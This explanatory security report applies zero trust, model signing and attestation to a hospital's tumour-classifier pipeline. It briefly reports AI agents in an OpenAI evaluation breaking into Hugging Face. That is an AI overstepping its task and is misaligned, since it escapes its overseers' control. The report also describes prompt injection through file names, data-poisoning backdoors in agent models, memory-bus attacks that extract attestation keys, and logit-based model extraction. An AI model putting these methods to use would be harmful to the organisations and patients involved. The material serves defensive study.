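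### What the laboratory builds demonstrated

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35), a practical guide published in June 2025, describes what is probably the largest published exercise showing that organisations can assemble zero-trust controls from existing products. NIST and 24 industry partners built 19 example systems from commercial products in a laboratory and tested them in scenarios that included stolen credentials, temporary rights for a single task and requests from one program to another. The first builds covered only some of the scenarios, while all were in scope for the last thirteen. They also used software that imitates attackers to check whether the defences responded.

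In the first phase, many of the identity systems could not work with other vendors' products well enough to act as decision points. Two early builds checked the user, the user's device and the device's health, but not the machine that held the resource. In the hospital, a job under such a system would prove its identity to the scan store without checking that the store was genuine.

Later builds often had several decision points, each with its own rules and information. One might record that a laptop had failed its health check while another recorded that its user was behaving strangely, with neither sharing this information. The hospital can expect the same problem if its cluster, scan store and model registry come from three suppliers. Unless somebody compares the three sets of rules by hand, a radiologist who loses her access rights in one system may keep them in another.

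The guide covers conventional office computing, such as laptops, servers and mobile devices, and none of its 19 builds is a system for training models. Its scenarios follow employees, contractors, guests and ordinary business programs. The scenarios closest to model training involve requests between programs, including programs in separate containers and in the cloud. A training job makes requests of this kind, so the results are encouraging for the hospital's design, but they do not show how the checks perform when hundreds of machines read a large dataset for days.

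The scenarios test whether a zero-trust build grants, limits or refuses access as its policy requires. They do not measure how many breaches it would prevent in a working hospital. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the number of incidents over several years at similar organisations with and without zero trust. NIST concludes that zero trust limits breaches based on the architecture's design and these functional tests.

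### The threats that NIST names

Rose and colleagues list seven threats that remain or take a new form in a zero trust architecture. The most serious is a subverted decision process. An administrator who can configure the policy engine may change a rule without approval or by mistake. In the hospital's policy, replacing "one version of the scans" with "all scans" would open the entire archive to every training job, and the enforcement points would apply the new rule. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every configuration change. The hospital could also require a second administrator's approval, as it does for releasing a model.

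An outage of the decision point disrupts training more than office work. A three-day job with one-hour credentials has to renew them about 72 times, and an outage of more than an hour can stop it. Longer-lived credentials would make the job more robust, but an attacker could use a stolen one for longer. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies of the decision point in several locations, which eases this trade-off but does not remove it. Saving the job's state every hour also helps, because an interruption then loses about an hour of computing instead of up to three days.

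Even under good access rules, an attacker with valid credentials remains a threat, as the labelling account shows. Monitoring offers limited help because much network traffic is encrypted. The organisation can still see where this traffic comes from and where it goes, and Rose and colleagues think machine learning can sort some of it into normal and suspicious. In a training pipeline, the destination is the most useful clue, because a job that legitimately reads the whole dataset every night moves about as much data as a thief who copies it.

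The records collected for monitoring are worth stealing because they show how the network is organized. Rose and colleagues recommend giving them the most restrictive access rules. They also warn about depending on suppliers whose products use proprietary formats, because replacing such a supplier after a security failure can be slow and very expensive. Before the hospital buys a decision point, it should ask whether it can export its access rules.

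The last threat comes from automated administrators, software that changes settings or enforces rules without a person. Such software may flag harmless activity as an attack or miss a real attack. An attacker might also steal its key, or trick it into doing something the attacker isn't authorized to do. In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote that how such software should prove its identity was an open issue.

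### AI agents that run pipeline jobs

That question has become more pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which steps to take and which tools to use. An agent in the hospital's pipeline might clean data, start training jobs and repair those that fail. A policy can list an ordinary script's requests because they are the same every night, but an agent's requests are harder to list in advance because they depend on what it reads.

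Suppose an agent repairs failed jobs by reading their error logs, which include the names of the files each job was processing. Somebody who can upload a file can give it a name that looks like an instruction to copy the scans to an outside address, and the agent may follow it. This is prompt injection, one of the threats Anthropic lists for agents, along with poisoned tools and abuse of the agent's identity. If the agent works under an engineer's account, it can reach everything the engineer can.

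Anthropic recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires. The repair agent needs to read error logs and restart a job with its settings unchanged. With only those two rights, it could still follow the false instruction, but the enforcement point at the scan store would refuse the request. The scheduler should give the restarted job its own identity, so that the agent never holds a credential for the scans. A successful attacker could still waste processor time by making the agent restart jobs repeatedly, but a limit on restarts would contain this.

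Anthropic also warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. An agent that corrects labels has the same power as the stolen labelling account, and can probably use it much faster. The hospital should have a person check a sample of its corrections, and cap the number it can make before that check.

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and short-lived credentials don't prevent tampering with those notes from causing harm later. If an attacker adds a false instruction, the agent may act on it the following week with a new, valid credential. Anthropic therefore includes protection of the agent's memory in its framework, which has three tiers for organisations at different levels of maturity. The company sells AI agents and security products, so it has an interest in persuading customers that they can deploy agents safely,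 but its advice on narrow permissions agrees with what Rose and colleagues wrote about automated administrators before such agents were common.

An agent may also go beyond its task without an outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. A hospital that lets agents run training jobs should therefore keep the enforcement points and their rules outside anything the agents can modify. It should also give a named staff member the means to withdraw an agent's identity and close all its sessions at once.

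## Verifying data, model files and hardware

Access rules limit who can change the hospital's scans and models, but they don't show whether a file is still the approved version. A stolen credential, a compromised download site or a mistake can lead to a different file appearing under the same name. The hospital can detect this by checking each file before using it. It can also require evidence of what a rented computer is running before sending it any scans. These checks offer some protection against suppliers of data and models, a threat that neither zero trust nor federated learning addresses.

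### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel in a scan produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The hospital can therefore record the hash of its tumour model after testing and have the server on the wards recompute it and compare the two before loading the file. The check fails if an attacker can replace the recorded hash along with the model.

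A digital signature closes that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The server on the wards needs the right public key, so the hospital either installs it in advance or relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms whose key it is.

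A provenance record lists where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the hospital's training set, it might show that the export script took 40,000 scans from the archive on 3 March, that a second program removed the names, and that eleven radiologists added labels. Each entry contains the hashes of the files before and after the step, so an investigator can trace a bad label back to the account used to add it.

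### One model file from signing to loading

A finished model is often a folder that contains several large parameter files and a few small configuration files. If the hospital signed only the parameters, an attacker could still change the configuration. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool called Model Signing in April 2025, which signs the folder as a whole. In the hospital, it would work like this:

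1. Two engineers approve the tumour model. The release program computes the hash of every file in the folder and writes the names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. The program obtains a signing key. It can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a public service that checks the program's workload identity and issues a certificate valid for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file beside the model. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, where the hospital can look for signatures it did not make.
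4. The server on the wards copies the folder to its own disk. It checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the hospital's release program.
5. The server hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or extra, it refuses to load the model.

The identity check in step 4 is easy to leave out. Anybody can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name, so an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model. The server should also load the same copy it checked, because otherwise somebody could swap the files between the check and the load.

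The signature identifies who released the model but gives no information about how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades the evidence about how somebody built a piece of software:

- **Level 1:** a provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service generates the record and signs it.
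- **Level 3:** the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the steps that the user defines.

Level 3 would prevent a compromised tool inside the build, such as the scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline, from forging the record. The tool could still tamper with the product, and the service would accurately record a build that included the tool. Engineers can often check a software build by repeating it and comparing the hashes, but this is harder for models because a training run of several days on many processors seldom gives exactly the same parameters twice.

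### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can run an attacker's code. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can write a file that sends the machine's passwords to an outside address and then loads a working tumour model, so the engineer who opened it notices nothing.

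PyTorch's "weights_only" option is supposed to accept only parameters and a short list of harmless functions when loading a model file. Security guides recommended it for files from untrusted sources. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers published a critical advisory, CVE-2025-32434, about a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that allowed a malicious file to run commands even with this option switched on. Version 2.6.0, released in January, already contained the fix, but teams that had followed the advice were still at risk if they had not updated the library.

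A safer solution is a format that contains no instructions to run, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A Safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of parameters. The rest of the file is plain numbers, which loading software only has to copy into memory. That software may still contain bugs, and some models come with separate Python code that needs the user's permission to run. The format also does not protect against backdoors, which consist of ordinary parameter values.

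The hospital could set its model registry to accept only safetensors files. If a supplier offers only pickle files, somebody has to open each file once to convert it, and should do so on a machine with no credentials or network connection.

### What the joint guidance asks for

*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, sets out a routine for applying these techniques to training data. The organisation signs a dataset when it arrives. Anyone who later changes the data signs the new version, and the database records each lasting change in an append-only ledger. Before every training run, the training job verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation aborts the run and audits the whole database. The guidance also recommends signature methods that will withstand attacks by quantum computers.

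Developers who supply a ready-made model should also certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. This assurance is weak because a developer who never checked for poisoned data can honestly give it. Under the guidance, suppliers should also provide evidence that their filters work, which partly makes up for this weakness.

The guidance distinguishes three situations for data from the web. In one, the dataset is a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. The guidance calls this split-view poisoning. Controlling enough content to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image collection COYO-700M. Hashes work well against this attack. The curator publishes a hash for each item, and whoever downloads the data discards every item that no longer matches its hash.

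Hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which an attacker makes false edits just before a site copies its content into an official snapshot, because the false text becomes part of the official version. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month at known times, and the analysis cited in the guidance found that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. The guidance recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

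Pages collected directly from the open web have no official version. The guidance suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. It advises organisations not to use such data unless they can examine it properly, and calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

Another recommendation is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples and make the model "forget" them, but experiments published five months later cast doubt on this approach.

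### Poisoned data with a valid signature

The thief who used a radiologist's account to write 200 wrong labels would pass every check described so far. Each label would carry the radiologist's signature, the hashes would match, and the ledger would show an unbroken history. Signatures can reveal changes made to a dataset after signing, but not poisoned data that was already in it. The hospital therefore needs to know how much poisoned data it takes to do harm.

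Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, which suggested that large datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random among the clean ones and ran each combination three times.

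Each poisoned document started with an extract from a normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

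- for the smallest model, 420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035 per cent of the training data;
- for the largest, 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no better protected. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a separate test, further training on clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

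These results hold for simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, which is about the easiest thing to teach a model. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The number 250 also does not carry over to other tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher. The attacker also needed enough clean examples, because a model trained mostly on poisoned ones misbehaved even without the trigger, which exposed the attack.

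In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the victim's computer. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

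| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures come from documents that state the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that acted out the attack as a conversation are easier to filter out and were far less effective, reaching only 3.2 per cent with the file path in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5 against 58.3 per cent at the largest size), so ordinary accuracy testing would not reveal the backdoor.

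The amounts of poison were much larger than in the gibberish experiment. The share of 0.1 per cent corresponds to 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, ten times what sufficed for gibberish, the command appeared on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and they did not test the file path at such low rates. Still, the 2025 experiments do not show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

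The evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models kept more of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for poison planted in public web discussions to make models favour one of two named alternatives. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15 per cent. One possible reason for the conflict is that clean training corrects a general preference, which shows up in ordinary answers, but does not correct a behaviour that needs a trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation, and all of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

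None of these experiments used medical images, so the hospital cannot use them to determine a safe number of poisoned examples for its tumour classifier. It can check which accounts and suppliers could each add a few hundred examples, rather than rely on the size of its dataset. If somebody discovers a problem, the hospital can use the ledger to remove everything from the source responsible and train again. The agent that repairs failed jobs needs a different precaution, because the hospital cannot inspect the web text used to train its language model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. A repair agent allowed only to read logs and restart jobs could not download the attacker's program, whatever its training data contained.

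### How a machine proves what it runs

Suppose the hospital rents graphics processors from a cloud company. It can encrypt the scans in transit and on disk, but the training job has to decrypt them to use them, and the company's administrators could normally read them in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects even from the machine's administrators. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE lets one party run the chip while the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA offers a similar feature for graphics processors.

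Before the hospital releases any scans, it needs to know that its job really is inside such an area. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. **Measurement.** When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. **Challenge.** The hospital's key server sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. **Signed report.** The protected machine creates a fresh pair of keys. The processor puts the measurement, its firmware version, the random number and a hash of the new public key into a report. It signs the report with a key that traces back to a certificate from the chip maker.
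4. **Verification.** The key server checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the hash of the training software that the hospital approved.
5. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the scans with the machine's new public key. Only the protected machine can decrypt it and read the scans.

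The policy engine can use the same report as evidence about a job's machine, and the ten hospitals could request one from each other and from the institute's server. The report describes the software at the time of loading, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved software.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In 2025, two groups of researchers broke this assumption with three attacks. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so somebody has to open the server to install it. One of the attacks, TEE.fail, also requires the attacker to modify the operating system.

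| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | DDR4 | read and wrote data protected by Intel SGX, extracted a key used for attestation, forged AMD attestation reports |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | DDR4 | extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | extracted an Intel key that vouches for both SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

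The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, the one for WireTap from SecurityWeek, and the one for *TEE.fail* from the paper itself (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work priced such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The Battering RAM attack uses a board that behaves normally during the computer's start-up checks and later redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. This evades the defences that Intel and AMD added after an earlier attack by the same researchers. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that, on AMD machines, it also let them plant lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines.

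WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. They exploit the fact that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. When a program signs something, it uses a secret one-time number k, a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry while the program fills the table. Later the program reads an entry, the same encrypted form crosses the bus, and the attacker learns those bits of k. In the usual signature scheme, ECDSA, the private key d then follows from

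d = (s · k − h) / r (mod n),

where r and s make up the public signature, h comes from the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. A single signing operation was enough to extract the Intel key in TEE.fail. For WireTap, the extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for a machine that has no protection at all. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel system. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed every check without being protected. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that the verifier cannot recognise a report signed with a stolen key. An attacker therefore doesn't have to touch the server that the hospital rents. A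 dishonest operator can use reports signed with a key from one compromised processor anywhere to obtain the scans on an ordinary machine.

The chip makers don't regard this as a flaw in their products. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such physical attacks are outside the protection it promises and that it did not plan to register a vulnerability. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors for additional protection against redirection, but doesn't claim that the mode stops an attacker who only eavesdrops. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the third attack, maintains this position. AMD plans no fix either, as it wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

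The makers published these limits in advance. But many customers rent a TEE because they don't want to trust the company that physically holds the machine, and the makers say customers still have to trust that company.

A hardware fix will take time. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that no software update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic, and proposes that organisations add their own endorsement of a machine to the chip maker's certificate. Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. The hospital could ask its cloud company for a list of processors and have its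 key server reject all others, even those with valid reports. A key stolen from an unlisted processor would then be useless, although a technician in the data centre could still attack a listed one.

Physical security can't stop every attack, because some need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates one on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack extracts a secret seed, which the chip combines with the firmware version to derive its attestation keys. Anyone who has the seed can therefore sign a report that shows the latest firmware on a machine that never installed it. A hospital that relies on attestation should exclude this generation of processors.

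The table sets out what each check establishes when it works and what the hospital still has to cover by other means.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | the file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | replacement of the recorded hash; bad content |
| Digital signature | the holder of a particular key signed this exact file | stolen keys; a signer nobody should trust; poison added before signing |
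| Provenance record | the recorded history of the file has not changed since | false entries at the source; wrong labels from a valid account |
| SLSA build level 3 | a particular service built the product from the listed inputs | malicious code or data among those inputs |
| Format without code | the file holds parameters and no instructions | backdoors in the parameters; bugs in the loader; separate code |
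| Attestation | a genuine chip loaded the approved software | extracted signing keys; flaws in that software; poisoned data |
| List of accepted processors | the report names a chip in a known place | people with access to that place; software attacks on the chip |

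## Protecting the deployed model

Once the server on the wards has verified and loaded the tumour model, radiologists' viewing software can send it scans and receive answers through a connection point called an endpoint. An intruder who takes over the server could steal the model file or go on to the scan store. Someone who can send requests to the endpoint can also do harm without breaking in, for example by collecting enough answers to train a copy of the model.

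### Five controls at the endpoint

The hospital can apply the rules it already uses for training jobs to the finished model:

1. Authenticate every caller. The viewing software presents its own workload identity along with that of the radiologist using it. Someone who plugs a laptop into the ward network gets no answer.
2. Authorise each request. A radiologist may submit scans from the hospital's imaging archive and read the results. Nobody on the wards may download the model, replace it or change its settings. A thief with her login can ask for results but cannot take the file or submit scans from elsewhere.
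3. Let only the serving process read the model file. The file stays encrypted on disk, and the key server releases the key only to the program that answers requests. Staff accounts and backup software never see the decrypted parameters.
4. Separate the endpoint from the training systems. The server may fetch approved models from the registry but has no rights to the labels, the cluster or the scan store. Radiologists' corrections go into a queue for review. An intruder on the server can read the scans that pass through it but cannot reach the training data.
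5. Limit and log queries. The log records the caller, the time, the model version and the answer. A limit slows down anyone who is collecting answers, and the log lets investigators find out who it was.

The third control is the main defence against theft of the model file. A thief who has the file has an exact copy of the model and can query it without limit or supervision. Encryption on disk does not help if an intruder controls the serving process, which must hold the parameters in memory. The outbound enforcement point is then the last obstacle. Suppose the file is 500 megabytes and the server sends 2,000 one-kilobyte answers a day, or 2 megabytes in total. With a daily outbound limit of 10 megabytes, an intruder would need about two months to smuggle out the file alongside the normal traffic.

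In the federated project, the institute and the ten hospitals all hold the model, so an attacker can steal it from whichever has the weakest controls.

### Callers outside the organisation

The hospital owns its workstations, but the ten hospitals might later offer their model to outside clinics or the public. Rose and colleagues state that "the tenets of ZTA do not directly apply" to a public service that has no login and so no credentials to check.

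The hospitals can require registered clinics to use long passwords and a second login factor, but they cannot install security patches on the clinics' computers. Rose and colleagues suggest watching incoming requests for unusual patterns. For example, if customers normally use a few common browsers, a sudden wave of requests from unknown or outdated ones may come from an automated attack. Laws may restrict what the operator can record about its users.

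The third and fourth controls also work for anonymous callers, because they don't depend on the caller's identity. The first two are much less effective when anyone can open an account.

### How answers reveal a model

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. The simplest method is to train a new model on the old one's answers. A rival company could submit 50,000 unlabelled scans, record the score for each and train its own classifier to produce the same scores, without paying radiologists to label the scans. Developers use the same technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models.

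*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes such an attack on commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Collecting the answers needed to train a copy cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the paper puts the price of a theft at under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the copy started from the same family of public models as the original. The paper therefore advises developers to start from a model that an attacker cannot guess.

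Some attacks recover actual parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two commercial language models. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and uses the scores to choose the next token. The last layer calculates all these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

z = W · g

Here g is the list of h internal numbers, z is the list of l scores, and W is the last layer, a table of l × h parameters. Since h numbers determine all the scores, the score lists can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects score lists for more than h different prompts can count those directions. On one open model, the count rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the true value of h, and then stopped. The same calculation gives the attacker W multiplied by an unknown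 invertible h × h matrix.

The commercial services did not show complete score lists. They reported the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to the token R that was normally the likeliest. For each token i they could then calculate

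zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B,

where y is the reported logarithm. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave them the full list, apart from a constant that does not matter.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of OpenAI's models ada and babbage for $4 and $12, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all four widths. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it. They saw no obvious way to extract anything beyond the last layer. Both OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the work.

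The tumour classifier is safe from this attack, which works only if a model returns more scores than its last layer has inputs. The classifier returns only two scores, one for "tumour" and one for "no tumour". A rival could still train a copy on those scores. The hospital could make each answer less useful for copying by reporting only the more likely label, but radiologists may need to know how confident the model is.

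### Large-scale copying in 2026

Developers of large language models now report distillation by competitors on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. They bought access through resellers that run large networks of such accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

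OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts in July to obtain the hidden reasoning that its models write before they answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives figures for this campaign and for an earlier case in which Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude. The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported totals.

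| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 667 in total |
| Customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | under 6 a day |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning | 16,000 in two days | over 4,000 | about 2 a day |

Some accounts probably sent far more requests than the average, but a limit loose enough for ordinary customers would not have stopped an account that sent six a day.

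Who was responsible is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports the accusation and names six companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A team planning its defences can learn from the account patterns without knowing who was responsible.

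Better authorisation would have stopped one of the methods used against OpenAI. The company encrypts a model's hidden reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the block's contents. This also worked with a block obtained from another user, until OpenAI closed that route. The second control should therefore check everything in a request, including whether an attached block belongs to the caller.

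### What a query limit achieves

Suppose a copier wants one million answers from a service that anybody can join. Reported campaigns have been both smaller and larger. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one that sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, while Anthropic attributes 13 million to MiniMax alone. If a is the number of accounts and q the daily limit for each, the copier needs

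1,000,000 / (a × q) days.

| Accounts | Limit of 1,000 a day | Limit of 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 20,000 | 72 minutes | 12 hours |

Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 makes copying take ten times as long, unless the copier opens ten times as many accounts. Either way, the copier spends more time or money, and the operator has more chances to notice. But a copier with 100 accounts can still finish in just over three months, and one with a network like the one Anthropic found can finish in half a day.

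The same limit protects the hospital much better, because the hospital issues accounts only to named employees. With a limit of 100 scans a day, a thief with one stolen login would need more than 27 years to collect a million answers. An attack on a small classifier may need far fewer, but even 20,000 would take 200 days. A query limit's value therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get another account.

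Services open to the public have to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The agencies also want companies to share what they find, because the copiers' software switches to another provider when one blocks it.

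Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that comparing users in this way requires pooling their queries, which is a privacy risk. For the tumour model, the pool would be a second archive of patients' scans. The hospitals could instead limit the comparison to times, accounts and payment details, but they would then miss campaigns recognisable only from the scans.

The advisory also recommends that a company subtly alter its answers when it suspects copying, to make them less useful for training. This would be dangerous in medicine, where a clinic suspected by mistake would receive a wrong result about a patient. The tumour service should instead refuse suspicious requests openly.

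Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* explains that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic now separates more strictly between accounts and conversations. Filters also block suspicious requests, and since 24 September the company has charged for some of these blocked requests, even when the customer is legitimate. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent. These results come from its own evaluations, and it does not know how long the measures will work. Copiers can still train on the final answers, and some also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, which query limits cannot prevent.

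Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, considers copying very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Query limits can likewise slow copying but are unlikely to stop it completely.

### Inputs that mislead the model

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. A scan has 250,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 250,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2.5. That could hide a tumour from the classifier without a radiologist noticing the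 change. Neural networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. The attacker can calculate the changes directly from a stolen model file, or estimate them from the model's answers. The request can come from an authorised user on a healthy machine, so the policy engine would have no grounds to refuse it. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and in February 2025 there was still no way to build a model immune to it, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). Filters can help. When Anthropic tested one with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to make Claude break its rules, the share that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The test used text, so it provides little evidence of how well filters would work on altered scans.

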